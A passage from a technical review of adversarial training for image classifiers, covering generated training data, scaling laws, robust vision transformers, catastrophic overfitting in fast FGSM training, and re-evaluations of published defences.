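The first 200,000 images add 6.5 points, and the next 300,000 add another 1.8. Going to a million lowers the result by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude that the gain levels off. Gowal and colleagues instead conclude that going to a million is harmful because the added images are less relevant. The two sets of 500,000 images differ by 0.7 points, which suggests that the choice of labelling classifier may matter too.

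The ratio of original to extra images in each batch also affects the result. With equal shares, each original image appears ten times as often as each of the 500,000 extra ones. With three original images for every seven extra ones, it appears about four times as often. This 3:7 ratio was the best that Gowal and colleagues found, 0.95 points better than equal shares. With all their tricks combined on a WRN-70-16, extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

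### Generated images

Many problems have no collection of 80 million similar photographs, so Rebuffi and colleagues made the extra images with generative models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Their best results came from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier then assigns the pseudo-labels.

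One million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%. Adding CutMix did not change this accuracy. A WRN-70-16 reached 63.58% with DDPM images alone and 64.20% with CutMix added.

Two other kinds of generator helped much less. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. To see why DDPM worked better, Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbour of each generated image, as they had done for CutMix:

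| Source of extra images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source | Gain in robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30% | 29% | 41% | 8.6 |
| DDPM | 22% | 20% | 58% | 6.3 |
| BigGAN | 12% | 11% | 78% | 1.6 |
| VDVAE | 7% | 6% | 88% | 1.1 |

A generator that copied its training images would score high in the first column and low in the second, and none of the three does. They differ in how often a generated image's closest match is another generated image, which happens when the generated images are too similar to each other or too unlike real photographs. The gain in robust accuracy follows the same order, but four sources are too few to establish a rule.

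Training on a million DDPM images and no real photographs gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real ones, even though the generator had learned only from those 50,000. A likely explanation is that the generator fills in plausible images between its training images, and adversarial training needs many such points to place the classifier's decision boundaries well.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), members of the same team used up to 100 million DDPM-generated images and trained for longer, reaching 63.38% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 and 66.11% with a WRN-70-16.

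### Better generators and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept most of this recipe but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. EDM has an FID of 1.82 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.28 for the DDPM images, and lower is better. EDM can also generate images of a requested class, so they don't need to be labeled separately.

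Their WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% under AutoAttack with one million EDM images, averaged over five runs with a spread of 0.12 points. That is about what the earlier team had achieved with 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs. Wang and colleagues then changed only the number of generated images. The second column below gives the average number of times that the network sees each one during training:

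| Generated images | Views of each | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 9 points without generated images and disappears with 500,000 or more. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains after that to a network too small to use all the data. But the fixed training length is a simpler explanation for why the curve flattens at the end. Every run lasts 400 epochs of 50,000 images, or 20 million images in total, of which about 14 million are generated, so the network can't benefit much from having 50 million generated images to choose from.

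Longer training raises robust accuracy when generated images are added. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Early stopping and short schedules therefore compensated for too little data, and neither is needed when data is plentiful.

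With a million EDM images, extra augmentation also stopped helping. Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH all scored between 62.81% and 63.30%, slightly below the 63.35% from ordinary flips and crops.

Improving the quality of generated images helps most when quality is low. Training on EDM images made in five steps, which have an FID of 35.54, gave 57.78% robust accuracy, still better than using no generated images. Ten steps brought the FID to 2.48 and robust accuracy to 62.81%, and twenty steps raised accuracy by another half a point. But FID doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. A version of EDM that generates images without a requested class had a better FID than the ten-step images, 1.96, but gave a lower accuracy of 62.45%. Its images need pseudo-labels from a classifier, and wrong labels may account for the difference.

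Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy with 50 million images and a WRN-70-16. On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 34.64% for the best earlier network trained without outside data.

On Tiny ImageNet, the gain from generated images depends on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. One trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, with the same number of generated images and training epochs. Most of that gain probably comes from the many additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

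Diffusion models may be useful for their internal representations as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training a classifier to match both the labels and these representations, which consistently improved adversarial training across settings and datasets.

### Depth, width and architecture

A larger network is usually more robust. Replacing a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments without extra data, and by 2.2 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments with a million generated images.

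The shape of the network matters as well as its size. Gowal and colleagues compared a WRN-46-15 with a WRN-28-20, which is shallower and wider. Both take about five hours to train in their setup, but the deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without extra data and 0.66 points higher with it. Each difference is only slightly above the threshold for noise, but both are in the same direction.

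Most of this work uses wide ResNets because earlier work did, and they may not be the best choice. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tests changes to the residual block that had improved ordinary training, and finds that many also improve robustness, some after small adjustments. The resulting RobustResNets are more robust than wide ResNets and have fewer parameters, both with and without 500,000 extra images. With very large amounts of data, a new architecture seems to help less. In Wang and colleagues' setup, a wide ResNet modified by Peng and colleagues reached 71.07%, only 0.4 points more than the original.

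### Scaling laws and the price of a point

If more data and larger networks both help, how should one divide a fixed amount of computation between them? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

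$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Both B and E depend on the FID of the images, so better images lower both the second term and E.

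Training costs about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations. The usual figure for language models is 6 × N × D. A convolutional network is more expensive because it reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and the ten attack steps multiply the cost again. With the budget C fixed, a larger network leaves room for fewer images. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

$$N^* \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}$$

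For good generators, the fitted exponents are about 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images. With a hundred times more compute, the network should therefore be about nine times larger and train on about eleven times as many images. If the generated images are poor, more of the compute should go to the network, because additional images help less.

By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. With the same compute budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16. Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

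Their cost formula makes it possible to compare gain with compute across both studies. The figures below are estimates and leave out the cost of generating the images:

| Network and training | Operations | AutoAttack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10, no generated images | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 54.37 |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million generated | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million generated, 2,400 epochs | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31 |
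| WRN-70-16, 50 million generated | 2 × 10²⁰ | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8, sized by the scaling law | 2 × 10²⁰ | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16, 500 million samples | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71 |

The first million generated images add 9 points without lengthening the training. After that, each step takes six or seven times as much training as the one before and adds fewer points, first 4, then 3 to 4, then 2.

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the curve and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

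The formula predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images not used in the fit, and networks sized with it beat earlier ones, which supports using it for nearby budgets. The ceiling is far less certain because the largest runs in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the prediction extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the architecture and training method stay the same. Two versions of the formula closely agree on the remaining loss for perfect images, at 0.48 and 0.52, but both assume that the loss approaches a constant.

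### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language and vision model, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the original images.

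People also misclassified many of the attacked images. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack seems to have turned the image into one of a different object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

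Robust accuracy is defined on the assumption that no change within 8/255 alters the correct answer. That assumption seems to be false for several per cent of the test images, and a network marked wrong on the altered versions may be classifying them as a person would.

The exact share is uncertain. Only three people classified the images, and they were not very independent because they belonged to the team that ran the study. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, and people misclassified some of the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack caused most of their errors but not all. The attacks also targeted one network. Attacks on another network would produce different images, so removing these 727 from the benchmark wouldn't necessarily make it a fair test of that network.

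Networks that are robust to small changes can still classify other images very differently from people, even though the two 90% figures match. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On the images made with a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The images were made to expose disagreement, so these figures don't apply to ordinary photographs.

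### Do the tricks carry over to ImageNet and transformers?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from ResNets and small images. On ImageNet, much recent work uses vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them. In ordinary training, ViTs need heavy augmentation, usually a mix of RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing. All robust accuracies below are for the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

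Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that the usual recipe works badly for adversarial training. With it, the transformer XCiT-S reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50, although XCiT-S is the better network in ordinary training. They then trained a smaller XCiT on a hundred ImageNet classes with each of the sixteen combinations of the four augmentations. Using none of the four tied with using only random erasing for the best robust accuracy, 3.84 points above using all four. They attribute this to adversarial examples already making training hard enough.

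Their full recipe combines light augmentation with a gradual increase in ε at the start and a larger weight decay. On the full ImageNet, it improved XCiT-S by 13.1 points, but because it includes all three changes, the whole gain can't be attributed to light augmentation alone. Their best network reached 47.60%.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about augmentation. They started adversarial training from the weights of a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet images, and then added heavy augmentation and longer training. They compared ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and with an "isotropic" ConvNeXt-S, which has convolutions but is laid out like a transformer:

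| Training, each row adding to the last | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Pre-trained start | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Starting from a pre-trained network improves every network by 4.5 to 7.3 points. The pre-training used the same images, and starting from a network trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k brought no further benefit, so the gain seems to come from easier optimisation rather than more data. The ordinary training used for pre-training requires extra computation.

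Heavy augmentation adds 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and nothing measurable to ViT-S or the isotropic ConvNeXt. This resolves most of the disagreement between the two studies. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights, where heavy augmentation can make adversarial training fail. Singh and colleagues saw the same failure with a randomly initialized ConvNeXt. Starting from pre-trained weights removes the harm, but heavy augmentation still doesn't measurably help ViT-S, so the two studies agree more about transformers than their conclusions suggest. Attention doesn't seem to be why ViT-S doesn't benefit, because the isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention and doesn't measurably benefit either.

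Longer training added about 5 points to ViT-S, but it was tested only with heavy augmentation already in place. The table has no result for 300 epochs with light augmentation, which might do as well or might overfit.

Singh and colleagues also replaced the step that cuts the image into patches with a few ordinary convolutional layers, which they call a "convolutional stem". With pre-training, this raised ViT-S's robust accuracy from 39.1% to 44.3%. For ConvNeXt-T trained from random initialization, it added only 0.5 points under ℓ∞ but 11.3 points under an ℓ2 attack that the network hadn't been trained on.

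Weight averaging and weight decay mattered on CIFAR-10 but hardly mattered on ImageNet. Averaging had little or no effect on robustness, even with CutMix and other heavy augmentation. Moderate changes to weight decay made no difference, although Debenedetti and colleagues include a larger weight decay in their recipe. A plausible reason is that ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and these runs pass over them far fewer times, so there is less overfitting to prevent. That would fit the CIFAR-10 results, where generated images made early stopping and extra augmentation unnecessary.

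The best network of Singh and colleagues reached 56.3%. More recent figures come from Reznik and colleagues, who chose four high-performing networks for their 2026 study and checked the published scores themselves:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
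| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |

The top three trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, while the ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule. The scores come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Swin-L is clearly ahead of the 56.3% network, but its lead over ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance. At similar size, a transformer and a convolutional network now perform about equally well, and both do far better than smaller networks of either kind.

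## Training on one-step attacks: speed, collapse and learned masking

With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with two for FGSM training. Researchers had still long dismissed FGSM training because PGD could usually break the resulting networks completely.

### Making one step work

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that two small changes were enough to make FGSM training resist PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image, and it takes a step of 10/255 instead of 8/255 before clipping the change to the limit. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

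| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

They also used a cyclic learning rate and did much of the arithmetic in 16-bit precision. With both changes, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and about 6 minutes. The original code of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a different network for 205 epochs, would have taken 83 hours on the same hardware.

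Most of that speed-up came from the schedule and precision. With the same settings, seven-step PGD also reached 45% in 17 minutes, so using a one-step attack made training a little less than three times faster. Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training, but this is true only in comparison with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. In the table, PGD training with the same techniques scores 4.6 points higher than FGSM training.

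On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 30.2% robust accuracy. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, reached 31.1% in 52 hours.

### A logged collapse

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such run with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

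Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment, saving a checkpoint every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Shortly before robust accuracy dropped, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, a warning sign of the collapse. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, from 73% to 80% in one pair of checkpoints 100 batches apart.

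Unlike robust overfitting, this collapse also lowers robust accuracy on the training images, so Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of them and stopped training when accuracy against it fell. For FGSM from the original image, stopping early produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy. Training had stopped about two-thirds of the way through, probably while the learning rate was still high.

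Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a stabilised version of FGSM for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, but robust accuracy still declined slightly with longer training.

### How the full step overshoots

A one-pixel example shows how training can produce the overshoot that Gomes plotted in masked networks.

Take an image with a single pixel of brightness 100, and let the attacker change it by up to 8. Suppose the network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the only wrong class by

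$$m(\delta) = \frac{(\delta-4)^2}{4} - 1$$

where δ is the change in brightness. The network is wrong when m is negative, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ):

| Brightness | Change δ | Score difference m | Loss | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | Correct |
| 102 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 104 | 4 | −1 | 1.31 | Wrong |
| 106 | 6 | 0 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 108 | 8 | 3 | 0.05 | Correct |

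At a pixel value of 100, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so FGSM moves it straight to 108. The network classifies the image correctly there, so the image counts as robust. PGD with steps of 2 moves the pixel to 102 and then to 104, where the network misclassifies the image.

Now suppose this network trains on FGSM examples. Each weight update lowers the loss at 108, regardless of the loss at 104. Bending the curve further, so that the loss drops again before the limit, lowers the training loss just as well as classifying the whole range correctly. Once the curve has bent, the FGSM images are about as easy to classify as unaltered ones. The network is then in effect doing ordinary training, which would explain why clean accuracy rises.

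This is gradient masking, although nobody designed the network to hide its gradients. Real networks can also be harder to attack than the one-pixel example. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten steps broke the network. A short PGD attack can therefore miss the collapse.

If the peak in the example moves from 4 to 3, the loss at 108 is lower than at 100, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small numbers of such "abnormal" examples, whose loss falls when the attack should raise it, appear before the collapse. This is good evidence for the overshoot because it shows the loss surface bending while the network is still robust.

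Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)$$

In the logged run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and PGD accuracy fell at the same time. Alignment starts high in an untrained network (0.85 for the ResNet-18), which is why FGSM training works at first.

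They also produced the collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small, noisy changes between neighbouring pixels, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

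### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because the network then trains on changes from the whole allowed region, not only those of the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples with every pixel's change enlarged to the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training doesn't need to include the smaller changes.

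Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the attack. Some pixels start out on the wrong side of their original value, so a step of size α doesn't take them all the way to the limit. The average squared change per pixel is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the square root of this is about 7.1/255. A smaller change stays closer to the image, where the gradient is more reliable. For α = 16/255, the result is the full 8/255, because a step that large moves every pixel to the limit from any starting point. This matches the table from Wong and colleagues, where this step size gave 0.00% robust accuracy.

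With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255. The random start therefore works mainly by making the step smaller, and it only delays collapse until ε is larger. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest ε at which training avoided collapse from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, it already failed at 8/255.

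### Keeping the gradients aligned

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty of λ times one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The penalty needs only one extra gradient, at a random point, but updating the weights then means differentiating through a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, without early stopping and under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, were:

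| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 45.90 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD, two steps | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD, two steps, with GradAlign | 47.76 | 29.80 |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04 | 33.24 |

The runs behind the two-step figure of 9.92% had a spread of 14 points, so some collapsed and others didn't. A second step makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

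GradAlign avoided collapse at every perturbation limit tested, up to 32/255, though clean accuracy there was only 23%. It is harder to justify at 8/255, where two-step PGD scored higher and takes only three passes per update. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, GradAlign reached 44.54% and random-start training 42.80%, so the gain shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. At 16/255, AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 20.56%.

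One-step training can still perform worse than ten-step training even when it avoids the collapse. On SVHN, GradAlign was 10 points behind ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 14 points behind at 12/255.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at the usual limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and GradAlign brought no benefit. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. That is the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10, but it comes from single runs.

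*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified GradAlign. They report that aligning the network's raw scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They also report that the alignment could be dropped if they kept the random noise on the training image.

### Cheaper tricks for FGSM training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, looked for remedies that cost almost nothing. They trained a PreActResNet-18 for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the settings of Pang and colleagues, at ε = 8/255, and tested the last checkpoint instead of the best one, so a late collapse would show:

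| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ten steps | 82.6 | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 86.3 | 45.4 | 41.0 |
| FGSM, random 30% of pixels masked | 82.4 | 48.5 | 44.2 |
| FGSM, larger stride in the first layer | 83.1 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| FGSM, smooth activation function | 74.9 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| FGSM, penalty on first-layer weights | 81.7 | 46.9 | 42.8 |
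| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.2 | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| FGSM, tricks combined | – | 49.8 | 46.4 |

Masking sets some pixels to zero before the attack computes its gradient. With 10% or 20% masked, training still collapsed near the end, but with 30% it remained stable. A fixed mask for each image also worked once it covered 40% of the pixels, as did fixed noise in place of a new random start each time. These results are consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that randomness isn't the important part.

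The stride is the distance a filter moves between neighbouring positions. Li and colleagues increased it after noticing that a small vision transformer didn't collapse under FGSM training at 8/255 or 16/255. A transformer's patches don't overlap, unlike those of an ordinary first convolutional layer, and moving that layer's filters by two pixels instead of one was enough to prevent the collapse. Two of their remedies therefore restrict the first layer, which is where the four-filter network had developed its noise-amplifying edge detector. The remedies may work by preventing such a detector from forming, though neither paper tests this in a deep network.

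Masking, the larger stride and GradAlign are within 0.4 points of each other under AutoAttack. That difference is too small to favor one for robustness, because each network was trained only once and the paper's error margins cover only repeated attacks on it. The combined result is clearly better than any single trick. It trails ten-step PGD by 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 for the random start. Part of the random start's deficit is the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, since that network has the highest clean accuracy in the table.

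### Drifting weights and later remedies

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. Here the trigger would be the FGSM change, which can reveal the correct label because the attack uses that label to compute it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share, but this describes the damage more than its cause.

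Pan gives the most detailed account of why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan kept a running average of the weights with a decay rate of 0.9995, which covers about 2,000 updates, or five epochs. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% with the current weights but stayed between 44% and 46% with the averaged weights. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. After the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value along the line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Because the loss barely changes, the gradient barely pushes the weights back towards the robust region.

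The flat loss is a better explanation for why a collapsed network doesn't recover than for why the collapse begins. Pan attributes the drift to random noise in the updates, assuming that the drift has no preferred direction. But Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in the measurements.

The proposed remedy is to check PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch and reset the weights to their average if that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6, which leaves a narrow margin for setting the threshold. On one random seed, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at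 7.94%.

Resetting can't keep plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore applied it to a stronger method that also penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of the four that used it, which averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only one of those four needed a reset, and Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. In a separate collapse, validation accuracy stayed high while test robustness disappeared, so the check would have missed it. All these results are for ε = 8/255, so they are weak evidence about the larger limits where random starts and two-step PGD fail.

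### What remains of the speed gain

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same ResNet-18, 100 epochs and no extra data. They chose each checkpoint by PGD-10 on validation images, so even plain FGSM keeps a network from before its collapse. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
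| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 42.5 | 37.3 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 48.3 | 43.1 | 32 |
| SSAT | 51.5 | 38.3 | 35 |
| N-FGSM (more noise before the step) | 53.1 | 47.8 | 32 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.1 | 48.6 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 52.9 | 48.0 | 94 |
| LIET | 56.0 | 50.0 | 43 |
| NuAT | 54.6 | 50.1 | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2 | 50.5 | 117 |

LIET, which removes label information during training, seems to be 1.8 points better than PGD training under PGD-50 but is half a point worse under AutoAttack. SSAT scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. ELLE averages 47.2% under PGD-50 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 25 points across runs. These figures are consistent with two sound runs near 47% under AutoAttack and a third near 3% that would still have reached about 37% under PGD-50. Even 50 steps of PGD can therefore badly overestimate the robustness of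 networks trained on one-step attacks.

One-step training can be two to four times faster than PGD training and keep most of its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-RS-CS trains 3.9 times faster and loses 1.9 points, while LIET trains 2.7 times faster and loses 0.5. GradAlign saves only a fifth of the time and loses 2.5 points. Pan's method with resets takes 63 minutes, about half as long as PGD, and is roughly as robust.

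Pan and Yao state that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The benchmark applies weight averaging to the one-step methods, but they clearly surpass only PGD training without averaging, which scored 44.3%.

LIET also comes close to averaged PGD on harder datasets. It is 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny ImageNet, in 33% and 40% of the training time. NuAT falls to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD reaches 26.9%, and to 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet. A method that penalises abnormal examples averaged 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet with a spread of 11.7 points, so even at 8/255 some remedies fail in some runs.

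## Published gains attacked again with stronger methods

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, two fast training methods scored 13 to 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50 steps of PGD. Corrections this large or larger are common in the published literature. When three groups re-tested large numbers of defences, many collapsed, while most versions of adversarial training lost a few points.

### Three large re-evaluations

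Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The defences had no formal proofs, but their papers claimed they could resist an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six completely and one partly. The other two, plain adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training, withstood the attacks. The variant's claimed accuracy was only about 16% at ε = 0.015, compared with more than 70% for plain adversarial training.

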